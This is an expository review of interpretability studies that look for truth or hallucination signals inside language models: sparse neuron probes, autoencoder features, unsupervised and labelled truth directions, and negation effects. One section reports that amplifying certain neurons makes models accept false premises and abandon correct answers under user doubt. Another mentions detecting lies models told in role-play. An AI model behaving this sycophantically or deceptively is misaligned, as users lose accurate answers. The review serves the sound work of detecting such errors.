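For example, a neuron with a value of 2 and a vector v_u of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 1. If the layer's total output has length 20, the score is 0.05. The score reflects that a very active neuron may have little effect because its vector is short. But it ignores the sign of n_u, so values of 2 and −2 get the same score even though they push the hidden state in opposite directions.

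The scores went into a sparse probe, which is a logistic regression with an added penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …),

where θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the weights on the neurons. This is known as an L1 penalty. When λ is large, it is cheaper to drop a neuron altogether than to keep a small weight on it, so nearly all the weights become exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. There were very few of them. In Llama-3.1-8B they made up about 0.002% of the feedforward neurons, which works out at roughly nine out of 458,752.

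The next table shows the probe's percentage accuracy in distinguishing fabricated answers from correct ones. The figures in brackets are for probes trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
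| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The probes learned only from trivia, so their success on biomedical questions is evidence that they generalize. Results on questions about invented entities, such as who manufactures a medicine that doesn't exist, are harder to interpret because a model can answer them faithfully only by declining to give a name. The probe may therefore have been detecting whether the model was answering or declining, which would also explain how random neurons in Mistral-7B reached 80.9%. The probe did worse than guessing in Llama-3.1-8B.

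It is also unclear whether the probes detect truth or familiarity in the trivia questions. The questions a model gets right ten times out of ten are mostly about familiar subjects, and those it gets wrong all ten times are mostly about unfamiliar ones. A neuron that responded to unfamiliar subjects would separate the two groups without representing whether the answer was true.

Whatever the signal is, it seems to arise before a model is trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues applied the same probes to the base versions of the six models, which had learned only to predict text. For all six, the probes ranked fabricated answers above correct ones better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.86 on trivia for the Mistral models. Later training also changed the weights of the H-neurons less than those of most other neurons.

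### Compliance rather than truth

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. One test asked questions with false premises, such as that cats have feathers. Another supplied a passage with false information, and a third challenged the model's correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Models with amplified H-neurons tended to accept more false premises, repeat more false information and abandon more correct answers. Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect. Amplification also made the models comply more often with requests they should refuse.

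The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones, though the trend was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, giving way to the user's doubts first became more common and then less common as the scaling factor increased.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, which includes fabricating an answer because the user wants one. This fits their results better than the idea that the neurons represent falsehood. A model that repeats a false passage is basing its answer on the prompt, and a model that drops a correct answer under pressure may not have changed its estimate of what is true. Alternatively, tripling the activity of any equally influential neurons might damage a model's ability to resist such prompts. Researchers would need a comparison with matched neurons to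 rule out this explanation.

The way they chose λ also makes it unlikely that the H-neurons are necessary for telling true from false. They picked the value that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy on TriviaQA after the selected neurons had been suppressed. They included the second term to protect the model's other abilities, but it would also tend to exclude neurons that the model needs to answer correctly.

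### Why a sparse probe's choice is unstable

Feedforward neurons often carry overlapping information because of the redundancy and superposition already described, which makes the selection of neurons under an L1 penalty somewhat arbitrary. Suppose that, for each answer, two neurons have the same value x, and that the probe predicts best when the total weight on x is 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions and the same penalty of 2λ, so there is no basis for selecting one neuron over the other.

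Real neurons are never quite identical. If the first is slightly more useful in one sample of questions, the probe will put nearly all the weight on it. In another sample, the probe may favor the second. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, instead spreads the weight over both neurons, because the penalty is 4λ for (2, 0) but only 2λ for (1, 1).

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search for H-neurons and added five diagnostics to check for this problem:

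1. Correlation. For each selected neuron, find the unselected neuron whose activity correlates with it most closely. There is cause for concern if more than about 30% have a correlate above 0.7 in absolute value.
2. Resampling. Repeat the selection on at least five random resamples of the training data. For each pair of results, divide the number of neurons they share by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets together. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, should average at least 0.7.
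3. Dense comparison. Fit a probe with an L2 penalty and take the same number of top-ranked neurons. At least half of the original selection should be among them.
4. Control neurons. Suppress the selected neurons and see whether the effect is larger than that of suppressing random neurons from the same layers.
5. Overlap. Repeat the search on other datasets and models and see whether it returns the same neurons.

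They offer the thresholds as rules of thumb. The models were Gemma 3 4B, which Gao and colleagues had also used, and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it.

The detection result held up. In Gemma, probes using four to nine neurons had AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine. MedGemma's AUROCs were slightly lower, but the datasets ranked in the same order. Cavus and colleagues also report larger margins than the original study on two of the datasets, but the two studies define the margin differently. Their margin is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original one is the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons. On TriviaQA, the probe from Cavus and colleagues had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on fabricated answers) of 71.2%, below the 76.9% that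 Gao and colleagues reported for the same model.

The first three diagnostics gave the following results for Gemma. The trivia figures come from a second run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a close correlate | Jaccard similarity between resamples | Also selected by the dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical questions | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
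| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close correlate outside the selected set. Close correlates may be common throughout the network, and checking randomly chosen neurons would help show whether they are, but the answer wouldn't affect the question of uniqueness. A Jaccard similarity of 0.45 means, for example, that two selections of eight neurons share five. So the search isn't random, but about a third of the set depends on which questions are in the sample.

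No neuron was selected for all three datasets. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, the trivia and NQ-Open sets shared one, and the biomedical and NQ-Open sets shared none. Four is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of ten and eight neurons out of 348,160 would almost never share even one. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was in both the trivia and biomedical sets in Gemma, and in the biomedical set in MedGemma. It is the best candidate for a single neuron with a general role, but Cavus and colleagues did not ablate it on its own.

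A probe can work on a new dataset even if a search on that dataset would select entirely different neurons. The NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, although the neurons selected on the two datasets did not overlap. Two separate sets of neurons can therefore carry information about the same errors, which is good evidence against a unique set of hallucination neurons.

### The effect of suppressing H-neurons

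For the fourth diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues set the nine trivia neurons in Gemma to zero and tested the model on 500 questions with five random seeds. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%. They take this to confirm that the H-neurons have a causal effect.

The effect is small. A fall of 2.4 points is about 12 questions in 500, and the difference from the random neurons is about five questions. The reported significance test compares the suppressed model with the intact one, so it doesn't show that the H-neurons matter more than the random ones. The results for MedGemma on biomedical questions strengthen this doubt. Suppressing the H-neurons lowered its accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%, a change twice as large.

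It is also surprising that accuracy fell. If these neurons caused fabrication, suppressing them should make a model more accurate or leave its accuracy unchanged. The scoring rule may partly explain the drop, since it counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that admitted ignorance instead of inventing an answer would get no credit, and a model that became more cautious in general would lose some correct answers. That would be consistent with the view that H-neurons promote compliance. But general damage to the model would also lower accuracy, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether suppression impaired the model's other abilities.

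Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an even smaller effect. They zeroed H-neurons in three models and tested each model on 200 questions per subject. The error rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and tripling the neurons' activity also had a negligible effect. They conclude that the neurons' activity indicates errors but can't be used to control them. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding about compliance, because they measured whether answers were correct, not whether the model gave in to a false premise or a doubtful user.

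### Transfer to other subjects

Vaddi and Vaddi mainly tested whether H-neurons work across subjects. In each of five models, they trained a separate sparse probe on each of six tasks and tested every probe on every task. The tasks were general trivia, identifying legal holdings, judging the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgement and spotting vulnerable code. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the tasks they were trained on and 0.563 on the others, and the gap appeared in all five models.

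Some probes did much worse than guessing on a new task. In Nemotron-4B, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement, so it usually gave higher scores to the correct answers than to the incorrect ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that a neuron can be associated with errors in one subject and correct answers in another.

A simpler explanation may be that the probes detect which answer the model gives. Several of these tasks have only a few possible answers, and a model may make most of its mistakes when it gives one of them. If it says "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in another, a probe that detects "yes" will predict errors in the first task and correct answers in the second. The probes transferred best between law and science, with AUROCs of about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both subjects require structured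 reasoning, but the tests' shared multiple-choice format could also explain it.

The results for trivia, biomedical questions and NQ-Open were better because the task was still to recall a fact and state it. H-neurons seem to generalise across topics within that task, but they do not generalise to other kinds of error, which a truth neuron would have to do.

### Neurons scored one at a time

All these methods select neurons as a group. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, instead tested how well each feedforward neuron detects truthfulness on its own. They fed the model a question followed by each candidate answer and recorded the neuron's value at the last token. For some neurons, they took the answer with the highest value as the neuron's prediction, and for others the answer with the lowest.

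Most neurons did no better than chance, but a few did much better. On a set of science questions with eight options, where guessing gives 12.5%, one neuron's reported accuracy was 35.1%. The probability of a neuron scoring that high by luck on 1,000 questions is about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁶. Testing many neurons makes it more likely that one will score well by luck, but not nearly enough to explain this result.

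These neurons still fail the strict test of selectivity. Liu and colleagues plotted the values of the most accurate neuron on a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, and the distributions for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The neuron tended to have a higher value for the right answer than for the wrong answer to the same question, but both values also depended strongly on the question. Like unit A in the earlier example, the neuron therefore has no cut-off that works across subjects. Its value for a single statement, with nothing to compare it to, would be weak evidence of whether the statement is true.

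A vote among many neurons is far more accurate than any one of them. Liu and colleagues used 30 labelled examples to choose the best 0.1% of neurons, then took the most common choice among them. For Gemma-2-2B, this vote averaged 70.3% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 49.3% for picking the answer the model assigned the highest probability. Using far fewer neurons made the vote less accurate.

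Neurons chosen on one dataset also did better than chance on all the others, though usually less well than neurons chosen on those datasets. But in several of the datasets, the correct answer is the most sensible continuation of a story or dialogue, so a neuron could do well on them by responding to plausibility rather than truth.

### The five conditions applied

The table scores each search on the five conditions for a truth neuron.

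| Study | Selectivity | Generality | Necessity | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Not tested | Partial | Yes as a group in some models, but possibly through general damage | Not tested | No: 35 to 655 neurons |
| Gao and colleagues | As a group | Partial: weaker on new topics, fails on invented entities in one model | Unlikely, given how they were selected | Changes compliance; verdict on truth not tested | Not tested |
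| Cavus and colleagues | As a group | Partial: no neuron shared by all datasets | Very weak evidence | No: doubling the activity hardly changes accuracy | No |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | As a group | No | No | No | No: selection varies between runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Only between answers to the same question | Partial | Not tested | Not tested | No: many neurons vote |

The most serious gap is that none of these studies tested sufficiency by setting a single neuron to the value it has for true statements and checking whether the model then accepted false ones. Ahmad and colleagues came closest when they swapped the core neurons.

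### Features from sparse autoencoders

Neurons may be the wrong units to search. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Each feature combines many coordinates of the hidden state, so a truth feature would not be a truth neuron, but researchers could still identify it, switch it off and test it as a single unit.

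*HalluSAE* (2026) reports that individual features match particular kinds of hallucination, such as confusing two entities or shifting a number. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) adapted the HalluSAE method to two small Gemma 3 models and eight multiple-choice tests. They measured how much each feature depended on the letter of the right option, the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers, and the topic and length of the text. A feature failed if it was in the top fifth for any of these four kinds of dependence. Of the 711 features the adapted method used, 95.5% failed in every setting where it had selected them.

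That criterion is strict. If the four measures were unrelated, 59% of all features would fail it (1 − 0.8⁴), but 95.5% is still much higher. The features were also barely better at predicting errors than randomly chosen ones, with an average AUROC of 0.775 compared with 0.761 for the random features.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then selected features that passed the check and changed them one at a time while the model read the question or the options. Of 41,280 such changes, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. The same change could push a model towards the right answer with one prompt format and away from it with another. These features affect how likely a model is to give each answer, but the effect doesn't consistently depend on whether the answer is true.

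Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate incorrectness from uncertainty. To find features for incorrectness, they compared right and wrong answers that the model had given with equal confidence. To find features for uncertainty, they compared confident and unconfident answers that were all right. In Llama-3.1-8B, 255 features were more active only for incorrect answers. Suppressing these one at a time changed accuracy by an average of −0.03 percentage points, while suppressing a single uncertainty feature in the last layer lowered it by 10.2 points.

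The incorrectness features might be copies of information that the model doesn't use. Some may also be flukes, since Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. The best predictors of correctness were features that responded to both incorrectness and uncertainty. Three of them together had an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 from measuring how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options.

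*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that no single feature in GPT-2 small explained as much as 6% of the variation in correctness. Linear probes, which combine more of the hidden state, explained more than 35%.

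## Truth as a direction across many units

Most researchers who look for truth inside language models read whole hidden states rather than individual neurons. They search for a weighted combination of units, like A − B in the earlier example, that separates true statements from false ones. Such combinations were easy to find for simple sentences, but sentences containing "not" have remained difficult.

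### A classifier trained on six topics

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published one of the first classifiers that predict truth from hidden states. According to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), Azaria and Mitchell's dataset contained 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. About half were true, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", and the rest were false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat".

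Azaria and Mitchell fed the statements to two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and recorded hidden states at five layers between the 16th and the last. They used a small neural network, with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to estimate from each hidden state the probability that the statement was true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains that they trained this network on five topics and tested it on the sixth so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject.

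Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. On the original six topics, accuracy ranged from 69% to 88%. This was good evidence that hidden states contain information that correlates with truth, but not yet that a direction represents it, because the classifier had hidden layers and could combine units in ways that no weighted sum can.

They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy, in percent, over three late layers.

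| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, with more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6 | 37.3–40.8 | 52.6–60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6 | 43.1–55.5 | 56.7–62.9 |

The results in the last column are especially disappointing because the extra training data included both negated statements from the other topic and the plain versions of the test statements.

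A probe with no relevant information would score about 50% on negated statements. A probe that ignored the "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the plain one, so on scientific facts it would score 17% to 19%. The actual probes scored between these two levels, as if they were responding to two things, only one of which changes with negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but doubted that the examples would separate truth from properties, such as being commonly believed, that coincide with it on settled facts.

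### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a few months before Azaria and Mitchell's paper. They wanted a method that could eventually find out what a model represents as true on questions that people can't answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, as they must if the direction represents truth.

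The method starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and answers each one both ways. This gives a contrast pair, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". The hidden states of the two differ in an obvious way, since they end in different words. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and did the same for "No". A linear probe then assigned each state a probability p of being true, and they trained the probe to minimise the sum of two terms:

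consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises uncertain outputs. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give losses of 0 and 0.25, for a higher total of 0.25.

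The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means true. A probe that outputs (1, 0) for every pair gets the same loss as one that outputs (0, 1) for every pair. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so no probe could score below 50%.

Over ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The average excludes a sixth model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. On GPT-J, the only one of the models built to continue text as current chatbots do, the method's accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for the model's own answers.

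The most interesting test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe wasn't just predicting what the model would answer. Most of the other models were not misled by the wrong answers, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried this method on their Llama model, using plain sentences and their negations as the contrast pairs. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average probability was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting the averages was supposed to hide it. Subtraction makes the two groups' averages equal, but the groups can still differ in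 other ways, and these probes had a hidden layer that may have let them use those differences.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this kind of failure is built into the loss. Take any feature h of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe answer p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

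consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0.

No probe can score better than zero. This probe would answer "Yes" with complete confidence to "Are cats mammals?", which has 14 letters, and to every other question with an even number of letters. Its answers would be perfectly consistent but unrelated to what the questions ask.

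The proof shows that such probes would have the lowest possible loss, but not that training would find them, or even that a linear probe could produce their outputs from real hidden states. Perhaps truth is so prominent in the hidden states that training usually finds it anyway. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which another feature competed with the right answer.

In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews, each with a statement that the review was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them instead identified the added word every time. In another experiment, the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's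 actual tone. A subtler version described Alice's general attitude to companies without stating her opinion of each example. The probes differed only in their random starting values, yet almost half of them learned her opinion on texts about companies.

Plots of the hidden states still showed a smaller division by the tone of the reviews within the banana and shed groups. The experiments are therefore evidence against the search method, not against the existence of a truth direction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a contrast pair, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

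Researchers could add requirements, such as consistency across "and" and "or". That would rule out the number of letters but, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, not every alternative. The beliefs of a consistent but mistaken person would satisfy the same rules, so at some point someone has to supply statements whose truth is known.

### The difference of two averages

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labelled statements but used a much simpler probe. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on sentences that the models very probably understood, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

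They first looked for the place where a model stores its verdict. A prompt asked whether it was true that Chicago is in Canada, and a second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto. They copied hidden states from the second run into the first, one at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Apart from the states for the city's name and those just before the answer, the ones that mattered were at the end of the statement, over its last word and the full stop. This is where Marks and Tegmark read the truth direction, which they defined as

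θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

the average hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

This method can be preferable to logistic regression, which looks for the weights that classify best, because those weights can point in the wrong direction. This can happen when truth moves a hidden state from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and some other feature s, such as the topic, adds s × (1, 1).

| s | True statement | False statement |
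|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0). Adding θ to any false state gives the true state in the same row. But θ is a poor classifier here because it uses only the first number, which is −1 for one true and one false statement, and 1 for another true and another false statement. The first number minus the second separates true from false perfectly, so logistic regression would choose the direction (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to a false state makes it true but also lowers s by 1, so steering with this direction would change the topic along with the truth value.

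The probes transferred well between subjects in the two larger models. Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". To check that the probes weren't just detecting plausible text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual passages that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These other probes did well on plain translation statements, where truth and probability correlated at 0.95, but worse than chance on some of the sets where the relation was reversed. It is reversed for negated statements because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

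### Making a model treat false statements as true

An accurate probe may still read information that the model doesn't use, so Marks and Tegmark also tested whether moving hidden states along θ changed the model's true-or-false answers.

They gave the models two labelled translation statements and asked for a label on a third. They added θ to the hidden states at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They measured the result by the model's probability for "TRUE" minus its probability for "FALSE":

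effect = (shifted false − original false) / (original true − original false).

Suppose this difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.45, the effect is 0.85. A value of 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. The reverse experiment uses the corresponding formula.

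| Probe trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons | Averages | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
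| Likely and unlikely text | Averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities changed whether the model labeled Spanish translations true or false, even though none of the probes had been trained on translations. In the 13B model, directions computed from averages had a far larger effect than those from logistic regression, although the two kinds of probe classified the translation statements about equally well. We would expect this from the example with s. None of the neuron searches tested sufficiency this way.

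The last row is a problem, though, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, still had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and suggest that it reflects the close link between truth and probability in the translation statements. If so, part of the other directions' effect may also come from making a statement look more plausible. Repeating the experiment on negated statements would help separate truth from plausibility, because true negated statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

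Training the probes on statements about cities and the negations of those statements made them more accurate on other negated statements. This may be because the probes found either a general truth direction or a compromise between one direction for plain statements and another for negated ones.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied to Levinstein and Herrmann with a picture that explains the failure. They proposed that two directions together account for most of the difference between true and false statements. For a statement on a given topic, the hidden state is roughly

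a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average for that set of statements, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

For "Paris is in France", τ and p are both 1, so the state is μ + t_G + t_P. For "Paris is not in France", both are −1 and their product is 1, so the state is μ − t_G + t_P. Negation reverses the general part but leaves the polarity-sensitive part unchanged. The table shows all four combinations, with both directions given the same length.

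| Statement | True? | Along t_G | Along t_P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | no | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The two directions always agree on plain statements, so training a probe only on those favors neither direction, and the probe will tend to use their sum. The sum separates the first two statements very well but doesn't separate the last two at all.

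If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths g and q, this probe's score is τ(g² + p q²). A true negated statement therefore scores g² − q², and a false one scores q² − g². The probe classifies negated statements correctly if t_G is longer, can't tell true ones from false ones if the two lengths are equal, and labels true ones false and false ones true if t_P is longer.

The values along t_P are positive when the sentence mentions Paris and France and negative when it mentions Paris and Spain, with or without "not". This pattern fits well with an earlier suggestion by Marks and Tegmark that a model might represent "close association", such as that between Beijing and China, separately from truth. If so, t_P would be closer to a sign of recall than to a second kind of truth.

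Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from the 12th layer of Llama-3-8B, where true and false statements differed most. On topics left out of training, the general direction worked for both plain and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction classified plain statements well but misclassified nearly every negated one. Adding sentences with "and" and "or" revealed no important third direction. They found the same structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B.

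They also built a classifier from the general direction and a separate direction for whether a sentence is negated. It was 93.9% accurate on new topics, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same plain and negated statements (94.5%). On sentences with "and" and "or", which were in neither classifier's training data, it was 75.1% accurate and logistic regression 70.2%. The difference was largest on replies the model had produced in role-play, for example as an estate agent selling a termite-infested house. Their classifier separated lies from truthful replies with about 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. That test used only 104 replies, which one of the researchers had sorted by hand.

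### The picture changes from layer to layer

All these results for Llama-3-8B come from one layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on other such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

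The lengths of the two directions explain this. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. These shares are roughly proportional to q² and g², so a true negated statement should get a negative score, as it does. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition within the model rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

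Marks and Tegmark had seen something similar in Llama 2 13B. They found one axis that separated true from false plain statements and another that did the same for negated statements. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then lay at right angles, and finally lined up. Given "Paris is not in France", the model seems to first retrieve whether Paris and France go together and only later combine this with the "not".

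A probe trained only on negated statements wouldn't reveal this order. A negated statement is false whenever its terms go together, as in "Paris is not in France", so a probe can reach perfect accuracy by reversing the association. A probe can therefore be highly accurate on one type of sentence at a layer where the model has not yet computed whether the sentence is true.

However, the account doesn't fully explain the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann read the last layer and two others near the end of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should have been dominant. They used an older model, more varied statements and a more complex classifier, any of which might explain the failure. They also read the last word instead of the full stop, but this made little difference in their initial tests.

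### Nine tasks of increasing difficulty

Poulis and colleagues also used nine tasks to test whether truth becomes readable at the same depth when a model has to work something out.

| Task | Example | Truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle layers |
| One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
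| Counting among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers |
| Counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany | Late layers |
| Two counts among six cities | 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late layers |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers |

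Counting among two cities behaves like recall, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. With five cities, even a probe trained on the five-city task had an AUROC of only about 0.8, and most of the drop had already happened at three cities. A probe trained on the two-city task scored 0.57 on the five-city task, little better than guessing. True and false arithmetic equations separated clearly only when they had a single operation.

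These results limit what to expect from a truth direction, but they may reflect the models' ability more than anything about truth. A model that reads "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" has to finish the calculation in one pass through its layers, without writing out intermediate steps. If it can't, it has no judgment for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't test how well the models judged the statements, so we can't tell how often a probe missed a judgment the model had made. The harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes.

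### Asking the model to judge

In the experiments so far, Poulis and colleagues gave the model only a statement. When they put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it, the direction changed. For the recall tasks, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one, and some probes trained without the question failed at certain layers when it was present. However, probes trained with differently worded questions had very similar directions. Including the question also helped some probes transfer from one task to another. At layer 25, probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to the recall tasks without the question, but averaged 0.96 when it was included.

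The question and the word "Answer" both seem to matter. With the question alone, the direction stayed close to the original one. An instruction just to read the sentence, followed by "Answer:", didn't improve transfer in the same way. The probe may then have been detecting output truth instead of input truth, since the model is about to give a verdict after "Answer:".

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had models propose an answer to a question and then say whether it was correct. A difference-of-averages probe, read from the last layer just before the verdict, had an AUROC of 0.815. When the researchers instead asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650. Negating the instruction doesn't change whether the proposed answer is correct, but the model should now say "No" where it would have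 said "Yes".

To correct for this, Jang and colleagues kept the question and proposed answer fixed, varied only the instruction, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. The differences were concentrated in a few directions, typically about eight, and finding them required no labels. They then removed the part of the probe's direction that lay within this group:

w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w,

where w is the original direction and the columns of E are the directions linked to the instruction. The corrected probe scored 0.802 on the negated question, almost as high as a probe trained on that question (0.805). The researchers had not used negated questions about correctness to find E, though they had used negated questions about two other kinds of judgement.

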